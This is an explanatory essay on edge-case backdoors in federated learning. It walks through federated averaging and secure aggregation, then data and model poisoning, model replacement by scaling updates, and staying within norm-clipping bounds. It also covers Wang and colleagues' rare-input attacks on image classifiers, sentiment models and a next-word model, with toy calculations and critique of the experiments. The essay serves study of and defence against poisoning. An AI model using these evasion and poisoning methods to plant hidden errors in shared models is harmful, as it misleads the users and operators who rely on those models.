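# Edge-case backdoors: planting errors on rare inputs in federated learning

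## Federated training and how a participant can plant a backdoor

Federated learning is a way to train one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. A central server keeps this global model and sends copies of it to the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their motivating cases was the phone keyboard. The text people type on their phones is well suited to training a model that predicts their next word, but it also includes their passwords and private messages.

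Keyboards are still a main use of federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains the language models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. It also lists other uses, including Apple's Siri and QuickType keyboard, medical records spread over several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks. In Google's older system, one Japanese-language model took 38 days to train and used 8.5 million phones. Other federations are much smaller. Deutsche Telekom's *Sovereign connectivity for medical research* (2026) describes hospitals that train a model on their own premises and send the results to a cloud service, which combines them. It also describes a separate network in which nine pharmaceutical companies train models together. Three American national laboratories have built a prototype language model in the same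 way, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*.

### One round of federated averaging

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the parameters of the current global model, a long list of numbers. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data, adjusting the parameters in small steps to reduce the model's errors, and returns the result. The difference between the model a client returns and the model it received is that client's update. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data the client trained on, and adds the average to the global model, which it uses to start the next round.

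McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, the paper that introduced edge-case backdoors, write it as

$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{n_i}{n_S}\,(w_i - w)$$

where $w$ is the current global model, $S$ is the set of clients chosen for the round, $w_i$ is the model that client $i$ returns, $n_i$ is the number of training examples client $i$ holds, and $n_S$ is the total over all the chosen clients. The term $w_i - w$ is the update.

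Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, so that every fraction $n_i/n_S$ is one tenth, and one parameter of the model is currently 0.50. Nine clients return 0.52, and the tenth, whose data are unusual, returns 0.72. The updates are nine times 0.02 and once 0.22, which add up to 0.40. A tenth of that is 0.04, so the new value is 0.54. The tenth client's update was 0.22, but it moved the parameter by only 0.022. This dilution is the first obstacle to planting a backdoor in the model.

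Federated averaging relies on all clients in a round starting from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged their parameters. The average did better on the full training set than either network alone when both had started from the same values, but much worse than either when they had started from different random values.

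Federated training is meant to handle clients whose data differ greatly. One person may write long messages in formal English while another writes short ones in slang, and a model trained on both is more useful than a model trained on only one. The server therefore has to accommodate some honest updates that look unusual.

### What the server can see

An update contains less information than the data behind it, but it can still reveal a lot about that data. In a typical next-word model, some parameters change only if the user has typed a particular word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who inspects a single update could tell which words the user had recently typed. They also observe that the server doesn't need to inspect individual updates, because the averaging formula requires only two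 totals, the number of training examples across the chosen clients and the sum of their data-weighted updates.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server those totals and nothing else. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 4. The first and second agree on 70, the first and third on 20, and the second and third on 50. The first client sends 3 + 70 + 20 = 93, the second sends 5 − 70 + 50 = −15, and the third sends 4 − 20 − 50 = −66. The server can't work out a client's value from any one of these numbers, but they add up to 12, the true sum. In the actual protocol, the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks uniformly random. Extra steps let the server recover the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop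 out halfway.

Secure aggregation protects clients by hiding their individual updates from the server. In the 2016 paper, Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that clients follow the protocol and left the analysis of malicious clients for a longer version. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) stressed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that secure aggregation also prevents the server from telling whether the sum includes a malicious contribution, or who sent it. Some federated systems don't use the protocol, so their servers can inspect individual updates, but clients lose some of the privacy that led them to take part.

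### Backdoors, and two ways to plant one

A backdoor is an error that an attacker chooses and trains into a model that otherwise behaves normally. Many backdoors in image classifiers depend on a trigger, an artificial mark such as a small patch of pixels. The attacker trains the model to give a certain label whenever the patch is present, and later adds the patch to any image they want it to misclassify.

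Bagdasaryan and colleagues focused on backdoors that need no trigger, which they named semantic backdoors. One made an image classifier label green cars as birds. Another made a next-word model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An ordinary user can set off such a backdoor with an unaltered photograph or sentence. Edge-case backdoors also need no trigger, and their target inputs must be natural but rare.

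Two measurements describe how well an attack has worked. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's target inputs, held back from training, that the model gives the attacker's label. The attacker wants both to be high, because the operator has no reason to suspect a model that does well on ordinary tests. However, backdoor accuracy may be measured on very few original images. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 30 images of green cars. The attacker trained on 27, and the researchers tested on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of the other three. A score near 100% on that test is good evidence that the model mislabels cars much like those three, but weaker evidence that it mislabels green cars in general.

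A dishonest client can plant a backdoor in two ways. In data poisoning, which Wang and colleagues call the black-box setting, the client follows the prescribed training procedure but tampers with its data, for instance by adding green cars labelled "bird" to its normal photographs. In model poisoning, which they call the white-box setting, the client can return any model it likes. Data poisoning requires less access, because the attacker does not need to control the training software on the device.

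Plain data poisoning worked poorly against federated averaging in the 2018 experiments. Averaging cancelled most of the poisoned client's contribution, and further training by honest clients soon erased what remained in the global model. On the image task, an attacker using data poisoning had to control 20% of the clients to match what model poisoning achieved with 1%.

The choice between the two routes also depends on where training takes place. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and training runs on the server side inside secure hardware that its operator cannot look into. Google built this for privacy and easier operation, but it also seems to limit an attacker who controls a phone to data poisoning, because the phone has no update to tamper with. Hospitals that train on their own premises can in principle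 still use either route.

Model poisoning overcomes this dilution by scaling up the attacker's update. In the example with ten equal clients and a parameter at 0.50, suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model in which that parameter is 1.50. If the other nine updates cancel out and the attacker returns 1.50, the new global value is only 0.60. If the attacker multiplies its update by ten and returns 10.50, the average is 1.50. Doing this for every parameter replaces the global model with the attacker's, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues named the method model replacement. In the notation above, the attacker submits $w + \frac{n_S}{n_i}(w_i - w)$ in place of $w_i$. The method needs a global model that has nearly converged, since otherwise the honest updates do not cancel. It also needs the scaling factor, which depends on how much data the other clients hold and therefore how heavily the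 server weights them. Wang and colleagues describe this second requirement as near-perfect knowledge of the system. Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered it less restrictive because they found that an attacker can approach the factor by trial over several rounds and that a smaller factor still gives high backdoor accuracy. In their tests, one malicious client selected in one round immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% without hurting main-task accuracy. The backdoor then faded gradually, most quickly when the attack came early in training.

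### The dispute over simple limits

Multiplying an update by ten makes it ten times as long, so a server might counter the attack by limiting the length of updates. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested this approach. Their main defence was norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a fixed bound down to that bound. They also tested clipping with a little random noise added. Neither defence requires the server to judge what an update is for.

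Sun and colleagues also let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the backdoor target. In the 2018 image experiments, only the attacker had training images with the backdoor feature, so no honest client had correctly labelled green cars to counteract the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had said that their attack did not depend on honest clients lacking such images, though the backdoor faded faster when they had them. Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, and the attacker tried to make the model classify certain writers' sevens as ones. Under these conditions, simple limits contained the known attacks with little loss of main-task accuracy. Sun and colleagues left open whether an attacker could do better while staying within the bound.

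Wang and colleagues replied the following year in a paper subtitled "Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning". They changed the target to inputs that hardly any honest client would hold, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels "truck". They reported that such backdoors get past norm clipping, added noise and some more elaborate defences, but did not claim to beat every possible defence. They also found that data poisoning, which had done poorly in 2018, can be enough to plant a backdoor when the target is this rare.

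The 2019 and 2020 results are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of targets. Sun and colleagues (2019) tested targets that honest clients could correct, while Wang and colleagues (2020) tested targets that honest clients would seldom see. Whether an attacker can backdoor federated learning therefore depends on which kind of target the attacker picks.

The attack also depends on how many clients the attacker can control. Wang and colleagues say it requires 0.5 to 1% of all participants. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) objects that poisoning research assumes unrealistic shares of compromised clients. That critique concerns untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse overall, but the share of clients required matters for backdoors too. Among the 8.5 million phones behind Google's Japanese keyboard model, 0.5 to 1% would be 42,500 to 85,000 compromised devices.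 In a consortium of ten hospitals, one dishonest member is 10% of the participants.

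## What counts as an edge-case input

Wang and colleagues define the inputs they attack by how probable those inputs are. Let $P_X$ be the distribution from which ordinary inputs come. A set of labelled examples $D_{\text{edge}}$ is a p-edge-case set if

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in D_{\text{edge}}$$

where $p$ is small but greater than zero. The condition covers only the inputs $x$. The labels $y$ are free, so the attacker can pick wrong ones.

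In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe edge-case inputs as ones that a model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never appear in training or test data. The formal definition is broader because it requires only rarity, so it includes a picture of random static as well as a clear photograph of an unusual plane.

### Why the probability of a single image is not enough

Taken literally, the definition covers nearly every input. Probabilities add up to one, so fewer than $1/p$ inputs can have a probability above $p$. If $p$ is one in a million, fewer than a million images are too probable to qualify. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about $10^{7398}$ different images. Almost all of them qualify, and so does practically any ordinary photograph of a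 plane against a blue sky, because the exact same pixels will hardly ever recur. If the inputs vary continuously, each one has probability zero, so every input qualifies.

One fix is to read $P_X(x)$ as a density, which measures how concentrated the data are around $x$. But densities depend on the units. Recording brightness from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255 multiplies every density in this example by $255^{3072}$, so a threshold $p$ is meaningful only for a particular choice of coordinates. Within those coordinates, a lower density means that an image lies in a sparser part of the data.

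The other fix is to use the probability of a whole region of inputs, such as all photographs of Southwest Airlines planes. This is closer to what people mean by "rare", and Wang and colleagues also refer to regions of small measure when they discuss detecting backdoors. But the region has to be chosen carefully, because anyone can draw a tiny one around a few ordinary planes. A useful region has to be a recognisable kind of input that people might actually submit and that the attacker can teach the model to mislabel as a group.

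### The five sets

Wang and colleagues built five edge-case sets by hand, one for each learning task, and report planting a backdoor with every one of them.

| Edge-case inputs | Data for the main task | Attacker's label | Examples for training / testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Airlines planes | CIFAR-10 photographs | "truck" | 784 / 196 |
| Sevens from Swedish church records | EMNIST handwritten digits | "1" | 66 / 1,000 |
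| People in traditional Cretan costume | ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes | one class chosen at random | 268 / 132 |
| Tweets praising the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Sentiment140, tweets marked positive or negative | "negative" | 200 / 120 |
| Openings of sentences about Athens | Reddit posts, for next-word prediction | an unflattering next word | 100 copies / the same data |

The counts for the two sets of photographs include rotated copies. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 pictures of Southwest planes from Google Images, kept 49 of them for testing, and added copies of every picture rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. They did the same with the Cretan photographs, starting from 67 for training and 33 for testing. Their appendix gives 167 downloads for this set, but the split adds up to 100, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The sevens come from ARDIS, a collection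 of digits from about 15,000 church records that Swedish priests wrote in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

These inputs are unusual in different ways. A Southwest plane belongs to a class the model knows but has unfamiliar paint, and a priest's seven is a familiar digit in unfamiliar handwriting. The Cretan costumes fit the description in the introduction less well. ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects, so it is hard to say which label would have been correct for a person in traditional dress. In the tweets, the unusual element is a single name. The Athens sentences contain no rare words, but few people will type the exact opening "Roads in Athens are". The Athens test uses sentences from the attacker's own training data, so a high score shows that the model has learned those phrases, but not how it would complete other sentences about the city.

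### Rare, or missing altogether

Wang and colleagues exclude the case $p = 0$ because they consider inputs wholly outside the distribution easier to detect than inputs in its tails. They also state that none of their edge-case examples occur in the original datasets, and that CIFAR-10 has no pictures of Southwest planes. If $P_X$ is the distribution of the images in CIFAR-10, the Southwest planes, their best-known example, have probability zero and are excluded.

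The two statements are consistent only if $P_X$ describes a larger population of photographs from which CIFAR-10 is a sample. This seems to be the intended meaning, because the same passage describes the examples as both in-distribution and absent from the dataset. A sample can easily miss something that the population contains. If one photograph in 100,000 showed a Southwest plane, a random sample of 60,000, the size of CIFAR-10, would contain none about 55% of the time.

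On this reading, though, counting can't establish how rare the planes are. Finding none among 60,000 random photographs would show only, at 95% confidence, that their share is below about one in 20,000. CIFAR-10 is not a random sample of the photographs people take, so it doesn't justify even that limit.

The reason for excluding $p = 0$ also fits federated learning poorly. The detection methods that Wang and colleagues have in mind examine inputs to a trained model. A federated server never sees its clients' training inputs, so such a method might flag a strange photograph once the model is in use but would not identify the client that trained the model to mislabel it.

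### Estimating rarity from a classifier

Wang and colleagues do offer a way to measure rarity, which an attacker could use to select examples. It starts from a classifier that someone has already trained on ordinary data. The attacker runs ordinary inputs through the classifier and records the list of numbers $h(x)$ that a late layer produces for each one. (The published paper uses the last layer, and the preprint the layer before it.) The attacker then fits a Gaussian mixture to these lists, which means describing them as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with as many clouds as there are classes. The estimated density of an input is

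$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{C} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\big(h(x);\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$ are the centre and spread of cloud $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that belongs to it. Candidates with a high density are too ordinary, and the attacker drops them.

Wang and colleagues tried this with a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They found much lower densities for the ARDIS digits than for MNIST's own test digits, and concluded that ARDIS can safely serve as an edge-case set.

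The method solves the problem of units, because the classifier supplies the coordinates, and it gives a fair comparison between two collections of images. It does not give a value for $p$ or show how often a client's data would include a seven in this style. The low densities may also partly reflect how the digits in each collection were scanned and cropped.

A more serious problem is that the late layers of a classifier mostly keep information that helps tell its classes apart. If the network ignores the paint on a plane, a Southwest plane will fall in the middle of the "airplane" cloud and look ordinary, however few such photographs exist. An input that the classifier confidently gets right will also tend to lie close to the cloud for its class. The two halves of the informal description therefore conflict under this measure, since inputs that are easy to classify will seldom have a very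 low density.

### Triggers, rare words and altered inputs

An attacker who doesn't use a pixel trigger gives up some control. A patch works on any image, but a backdoor on Southwest planes can't make the model misread a picture of something else. The title of *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) suggests that work on alternatives to the pixel patch continues.

Some trigger attacks also rely on rarity. Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, used "cf", "mn" and "bb" as trigger words because such strings hardly ever occur in normal text. When one of them appears in a news article, the model assigns the article to the attacker's class, whatever its topic. This attack inserts a rare word into ordinary text, whereas Wang and colleagues use whole rare inputs that already exist. Yoo and Kwak make the same distinction. The Lanthimos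 tweets resemble a trigger attack, since a rare name in a tweet can work much like a trigger word, and an attacker could add the name to other tweets. They still count as edge-case inputs because people praise the director online without any help from the attacker.

Unlike both kinds of backdoor, adversarial examples do not change the model. The attacker instead changes the input slightly so that an honestly trained model errs on it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Using adversarial examples would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor in the shared model would make every car misread the unaltered advertisement.

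### Semantic, out-of-distribution and subpopulation attacks

Edge-case backdoors are most closely related to the semantic backdoors that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described in 2018. Semantic backdoors are the wider category because the attacker's chosen feature does not have to be rare. It can occur naturally, such as the colour of a car, or be one that only the attacker can produce, such as a special hat. Later authors do not always distinguish the two terms. *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) classifies trigger-free backdoors by how their inputs relate to honest clients' data, and treats "edge-distribution" and "semantic" as two names for the same group, with Southwest planes as the example.

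Neves reserves "out-of-distribution" for inputs from a class that the honest data do not include. The idea came from a crash in which a Tesla sped up and hit a camel on a highway. One hypothesis is that the driving software had never been trained on camels and mistook the animal for a cloud of sand. An attacker could deliberately teach a model to make the same mistake. Under this definition, a Southwest plane is an edge case because "airplane" is one of CIFAR-10's classes, while the Cretan costumes are arguably out of distribution.

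Neves also thinks that out-of-distribution backdoors are probably the stealthiest kind, because developers don't think of testing on such inputs. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' remark that inputs with $p = 0$ are easier to detect, but both can be right because they concern different checks. A filter on incoming images may well flag a camel as unlike anything in the training data, while an operator who only measures accuracy on the known classes will never test the model on a camel.

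Subpopulation poisoning also targets natural inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines a subpopulation as a set of inputs that lie close together under some measure of distance. The attacker picks one with a filter function, which returns 1 for inputs inside the subpopulation and 0 for all others, and adds mislabelled examples to the training data. The attack succeeds if the error rate rises a lot inside the subpopulation and hardly at all outside it. *Fragile Giants* (2024) contrasts this with attacks on a list of known points, because the target is a distribution and the attacker need not know in advance which of its members will appear.

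Wang and colleagues' definition describes exactly such a list. The points need not resemble one another, so a single edge-case set could contain one plane, one seven and one costume. In their image and tweet experiments, however, they train on some examples and test on others of the same kind, which amounts to attacking a subpopulation. Their attack differs from other subpopulation attacks mainly in requiring the inputs to be rare. Jagielski and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 100 clusters, so the average cluster held 1% of the images, and they produced an error rate of 74% on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation with only 126 poisoned examples. They used centralised training, where no averaging over clients dilutes the attacker's contribution. In that setting, a natural target evidently doesn't have to be very rare for poisoning to work.

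### What the reviewers objected to

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, asked Wang and colleagues how their attack differed from the 2018 semantic backdoors, such as the one on cars with racing stripes. They replied that semantic categories need not be rare, since they include common pictures, such as planes in a blue sky, as well as rare ones, such as planes from the small airline WOW. They added that data poisoning had probably done badly in 2018 because cars with racing stripes were not enough of an edge case.

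The 2018 experiments make this answer hard to accept as it stands. Besides the 30 green cars, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 21 CIFAR-10 images of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a striped wall. Even the green cars make up no more than 0.06% of CIFAR-10. Only the attacker trained on such images, so the honest clients' data lacked them, just as it lacked Southwest planes in the 2020 experiments. If an edge case is a recognisable kind of input with a probability below, say, one in a thousand, all three kinds of car image qualify.

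The poor results of 2018 may have had other causes. The attacker had 18 different pictures of racing stripes to train on, against 196 pictures of Southwest planes before rotation, and the networks and numbers of clients also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from a rarer target. The reviewer's doubt about novelty therefore seems fair as far as the inputs are concerned. Wang and colleagues added the claim that rarity makes the attack work, and a systematic attempt to exploit it. The meta-review of their paper nevertheless calls edge-case backdoors a new class of attack.

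The same reviewer found the construction of the sets "loosely defined", and asked whether almost any other data, including the photographs in CIFAR-10, would also qualify if ARDIS does so because it has a low density under a model of MNIST. The authors agreed that CIFAR-10 would qualify and that an attack using it would work. They argued that such a backdoor would do little harm because people are unlikely to give a digit classifier photographs like these. They also conceded that constructing a good edge-case set is not trivial.

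This reply is sensible, but it adds a requirement that isn't in the definition, that real users might submit the input. It also gives a different reason for excluding foreign data. The paper's reason was that such inputs are easy to detect.

Another reviewer asked whether the experimental sets have the exponentially small probability that one of the paper's theoretical results assumes. The reply cited the comparison between MNIST and ARDIS, with the attack's success as further support. The second argument is circular if rarity is also meant to explain the success. Both reviewers kept their original ratings after reading the replies.

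### Improbable in the data, or absent from honest clients

The first of these reviewers also asked who held the edge-case examples, and the authors confirmed that by default only the attacker did. An input can therefore be rare because it is improbable in the data as a whole, as in the definition, or because it is absent from the honest clients' data, as in the default experiments.

Suppose 1,000 honest clients hold 500 photographs each, and 100 of the 500,000 photographs, or one in 5,000, show Cretan costumes. The server picks ten clients at random per round. If one client in Crete holds all 100 costume photographs, that client takes part in 1% of the rounds. If 100 clients hold one each, at least one of them takes part in about 65% of the rounds. The costumes are equally rare under the definition in both federations, but correctly labelled examples appear in far more rounds in the second.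 When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients a share of the edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack became weaker, although the inputs were just as unusual as before.

Some backdoors work better than others even when honest clients have no examples of the target inputs. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' 2018 experiments, no honest client had images of green cars or striped walls, yet the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one. They suspected that green cars are closer to the images honest clients do have, so ordinary training is more likely to overwrite the false label. If they are right, a backdoor's success also depends on how much its target resembles the honest clients' data.

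An attacker can estimate the first kind of rarity from public data, as in the comparison of MNIST with ARDIS, but can only guess at the second, because the other clients don't share their data. The server is in much the same position. What counts as rare also varies between federations. Sentences about Athens may be scarce among the Reddit users in these experiments, but they would be common on phones in Greece.

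## Why a backdoor on rare inputs survives averaging

Averaging shrinks a dishonest client's contribution but does not reverse it. In the earlier example with ten equal clients, an update of 0.22 moved a parameter by only 0.022. That small change lasts if nothing in the other clients' data pushes the parameter back, and the attacker's next update then starts from the new value. Wang and colleagues explain that data poisoning succeeds because the attacker plants a little of the backdoor in this way each time it takes part.

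Whether anything pushes back depends on what the honest clients hold. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on the client's own examples. Let $\ell(w)$ be the loss on a rare input with its correct label, and let $\Delta$ be the change that one honest client makes to the parameters. For small changes,

$$\ell(w + \Delta) - \ell(w) \approx \nabla \ell(w) \cdot \Delta$$

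where the gradient $\nabla \ell(w)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. If the client holds the rare input with its correct label, $\Delta$ includes a step against this gradient, which lowers the loss, and the step is usually larger the more wrong the model is. If the client has no such input, $\Delta$ comes entirely from other examples. It then corrects the error only by accident, where those examples happen to call for changes to the same parameters in the same direction.

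### A toy example with ten clients

Suppose the model gives the rare input a single score, and labels it "truck" if the score is above zero and "airplane" if it is below. The score starts at −1. The same ten clients train in every round, with equal weight, and one of them is an attacker. In each round, the attacker trains its copy of the model until the score has moved halfway towards +1. An honest client with correctly labelled examples of the input moves the score in its copy halfway towards −1, and an honest client without examples leaves the score unchanged.

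If no honest client has any examples, the attacker moves its copy from −1 to 0 in the first round. Its update is +1, the other nine updates are zero, and the average raises the global score to −0.9. In the second round the attacker's update is +0.95, which brings the score to −0.805. Each later step is smaller but still raises the score. After 14 rounds the score is just above zero, and the model classifies the plane as a truck.

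Suppose three of the nine honest clients hold correctly labelled examples. The first round is the same as before, because the model is still right and these clients have nothing to correct. In the second round, each of them returns −0.05 against the attacker's +0.95, so the score rises only to −0.82. Their corrections grow with the error until the score reaches −0.5, where the three honest updates of −0.25 each cancel the attacker's +0.75 and the score stops rising. The model keeps answering "airplane" however long the attack lasts. Even one such client would be enough, since the score would approach zero without crossing it.

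The example leaves out accidental correction. Suppose training on ordinary planes also closes 1% of the gap between the score and −1 in every round. An attacker that takes part in every round still succeeds, and the score settles at about +0.67. An attacker that takes part in one round out of ten never gets the score above about −0.29, because the honest clients undo too much of its work in between. So if there is any accidental correction, how often the attacker takes part can determine whether the backdoor works, as well as how soon.

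A backdoor on rare inputs also fades more slowly after the attacker leaves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspected that their backdoors on common sentences faded faster because honest clients' data contained those sentences.

### Three ways to push the model

Wang and colleagues built three attacks on this principle. The simplest is data poisoning, in which the client trains its copy of the model on mislabelled edge-case examples mixed with correctly labelled ordinary ones. The ordinary examples keep the copy accurate on the main task.

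The other two are forms of model poisoning. In one, the attacker trains on the same kind of mixture but uses projected gradient descent to keep its model within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the global model. It periodically measures how far its parameters have moved from the global model, and if the distance exceeds $\delta$, it pulls them straight back to distance $\delta$. The attacker can then train for as long as it likes without producing an unusually large update.

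The last attack also scales the update, as in model replacement. The attacker keeps its model close enough to the global one that the scaled update is no longer than $\delta$. With ten equal clients, the attacker trains within $\delta/10$ of the global model and multiplies the update by ten.

Scaling therefore does not let the attacker move the global model any further in one round. With or without it, the submitted update has length at most $\delta$, and averaging reduces the resulting step to at most $\delta/10$. Without scaling, the global model moves only a tenth of the way towards a model that has the backdoor, and the backdoor need not be a tenth as strong there. With scaling, the global model becomes the model that the attacker trained, under the same conditions as in ordinary model replacement.

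### The experiments of 2020

Wang and colleagues simulated all five federations on rented Amazon servers. The image classifiers were versions of LeNet and VGG, two older families of networks, and the text models were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. Based on the layer sizes in the paper's appendix, the CIFAR-10 network had about 9.2 million parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards. All the models were already partly trained when federated training began. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, started with a main-task accuracy of 77.68%.

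| Dataset | Model | Clients in total | Clients per round | Edge-case examples for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-9 | 200 | 10 | 784 |
| EMNIST | LeNet | 3,383 | 30 | 66 |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 1,000 | 10 | 268 |
| Sentiment140 | LSTM | 1,948 | 10 | 200 |
| Reddit | LSTM | 80,000 | 100 or 10 | 100 copies |

The paper gives the number of Reddit clients per round as 100 in the main text but as 10 in the appendix, both in the table of settings and in the description of some additional tests. This matters because a client with an average amount of data has a tenth of the weight in a round of 10 but only a hundredth in a round of 100.

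On EMNIST, the attacker also had more weight than an average client because it trained on more images. It used 66 Swedish sevens and 100 ordinary digits, for a total of 166, while an average client holds about 101. In a round of 30 clients, this gives the attacker about 5.4% of the weight, compared with an equal share of 3.3%.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacks against defenses that clip update norms, add noise or discard outlying updates. They used data poisoning against plain averaging to study the effects of the attacker's data, the frequency of attacks and the size of the model.

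### What the attacker trains on

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues varied the share of Southwest planes in the attacker's data. The attack was weak when the share was too small, which they think explains why data poisoning did badly in earlier work. It was also weak when the attacker trained only on Southwest planes. They report that all three attacks perform well once edge cases make up more than half of the attacker's data. This can't be a strict requirement, since the mixture they describe for EMNIST is only 40% edge cases.

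The pure set's failure is consistent with honest clients correcting the error. If every image in the attacker's data is labelled "truck", the model can fit them most easily by answering "truck" more often for every input. Honest clients have many ordinary images of planes, cats and ships, so their training reverses that change at once. Mixing in ordinary images forces the attacker's copy of the model to confine the error to the rare inputs, where honest clients have little data to correct it. Wang and colleagues neither propose nor test this explanation.

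The appendix reports that a pure edge-case set worked slightly better on "Task 1", which is CIFAR-10. This appears to contradict the main text, but "Task 1" is probably a slip for task 2, because the passage's heading and figure caption refer to tasks 2 and 4, the digits and the tweets. If so, the best mixture differs by task. The appendix adds that pure edge-case data produce larger updates, which gives an attacker facing a defence another reason to mix.

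### How often the attacker takes part

In most of the experiments, one attacker took part in every tenth round. On ImageNet it was every fourth round. The server normally picks clients at random, so these fixed schedules don't show how many clients an attacker would need. On CIFAR-10, a given client is picked once in 20 rounds on average, so an attacker would need two of the 200 clients to take part in one round in ten. On Reddit it would need about 800 clients with ten clients per round, or 80 with 100 per round. The ImageNet schedule corresponds to 25 of 1,000 clients, or 2.5%, which is well above the 0.5 to 1% that the paper says is enough.

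Wang and colleagues varied how often the attacker took part in training on CIFAR-10. In one set of runs, a single attacker took part in every round, or in every 10th, 20th or 100th round. In the other, the attacker controlled a fixed 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the 200 clients (1, 2, 4 or 10 clients) and could act only when the server picked one of them. This produced on average one malicious update every 20, 10, 5 or 2 rounds, respectively. The backdoor took hold more slowly when the attacker took part less often.

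They conclude that even a very infrequent attacker succeeds if training runs for long enough, but their runs can't establish this. Their other CIFAR-10 experiments lasted 500 rounds, in which an attacker with a frequency of 0.01 takes part only about five times. The conclusion holds if honest training never affects the backdoor. If honest training accidentally corrects it even a little, as in the toy example, the backdoor stops growing when the attacker's frequency falls below some threshold.

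*STAIN-FL* (2026), a more recent experiment, also found that backdoors reached a higher peak accuracy when attackers took part continuously rather than sparsely. Under plain averaging, backdoor accuracy peaked at 77.1% on average for continuous attacks and 56.7% for sparse ones. Under FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that discourages clients from moving far from the global model, the peaks were 72.6% and 54.2%. The attack relies on contextual triggers, so the figures don't carry over directly to natural rare inputs.

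### When honest clients hold some of the rare inputs

The toy example predicts that a few correctly labelled examples will greatly weaken the attack. Wang and colleagues tested this on all five tasks by dividing the edge-case examples between the attacker, who mislabelled them, and some honest clients, who labelled them correctly. The attacker held 100%, 50% or 10% of the examples. The rest went to about 2% of the honest clients when the attacker held 50%, and to about 5% of them when the attacker held 10%. The attack weakened on every task as the honest clients' share of the examples rose, but they describe it as still relatively strong when the attacker held 50%.

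A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper expected a much lower backdoor accuracy when half of the edge-case examples in the training data had correct labels. The reviewer asked whether the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples were distributed differently across clients, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that they were. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker had 100 Southwest images, while five of the 200 honest clients had 20 each. They chose this split so that clients with correct examples would be unlikely to erase the backdoor.

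Client selection makes this equal split unequal. The attacker took part in every tenth round with 100 mislabelled images, or ten per round on average. Each round used ten of the 200 clients, so one of the five honest holders took part about once every four rounds, which averages to five correctly labelled images per round. The wrong label therefore entered training about twice as often as the right one.

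The toy example also fits these numbers poorly because it gives every holder the same pull. Honest holders appeared two and a half times as often as the attacker, so with equal pulls the score would settle at about −0.43 and the backdoor would fail. If a client's pull is proportional to the number of rare images it holds, the score settles at about +0.33 and the backdoor works, as it did in the experiment. If the attacker holds 10% of the images, the same estimate favours the honest clients by more than four to one. Concentrating the rare examples in one client seems to contribute a lot to the attack's success.

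In the extra Reddit tests in their appendix, Wang and colleagues spread the honest examples far more widely. They took the openings about Athens, gave them flattering endings, and scattered 40,000 or 72,000 copies at random over the 80,000 clients. With ten clients per round, an average round included about five or nine flattering copies. The attacker contributed 100 copies every tenth round, which again averages ten per round. The attacker's copies therefore still outnumbered the flattering ones by about two to one in the setting labelled "50%", and the numbers were nearly equal in the "90%" setting.

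### Wider models

Large neural networks can fit even random labels perfectly, so Wang and colleagues expected a backdoor to be easier to plant in a model with more parameters. They tested this on two tasks, with an attacker in every tenth round. For CIFAR-10, they halved and doubled the width of the network's layers. For the tweets, they varied the length of the lists of numbers that represent words, from 25 to 200. As expected, the backdoor was easier to plant in the wider image network and harder in the thinner one, and in the text model it was easy to plant at lengths of 100 and above.

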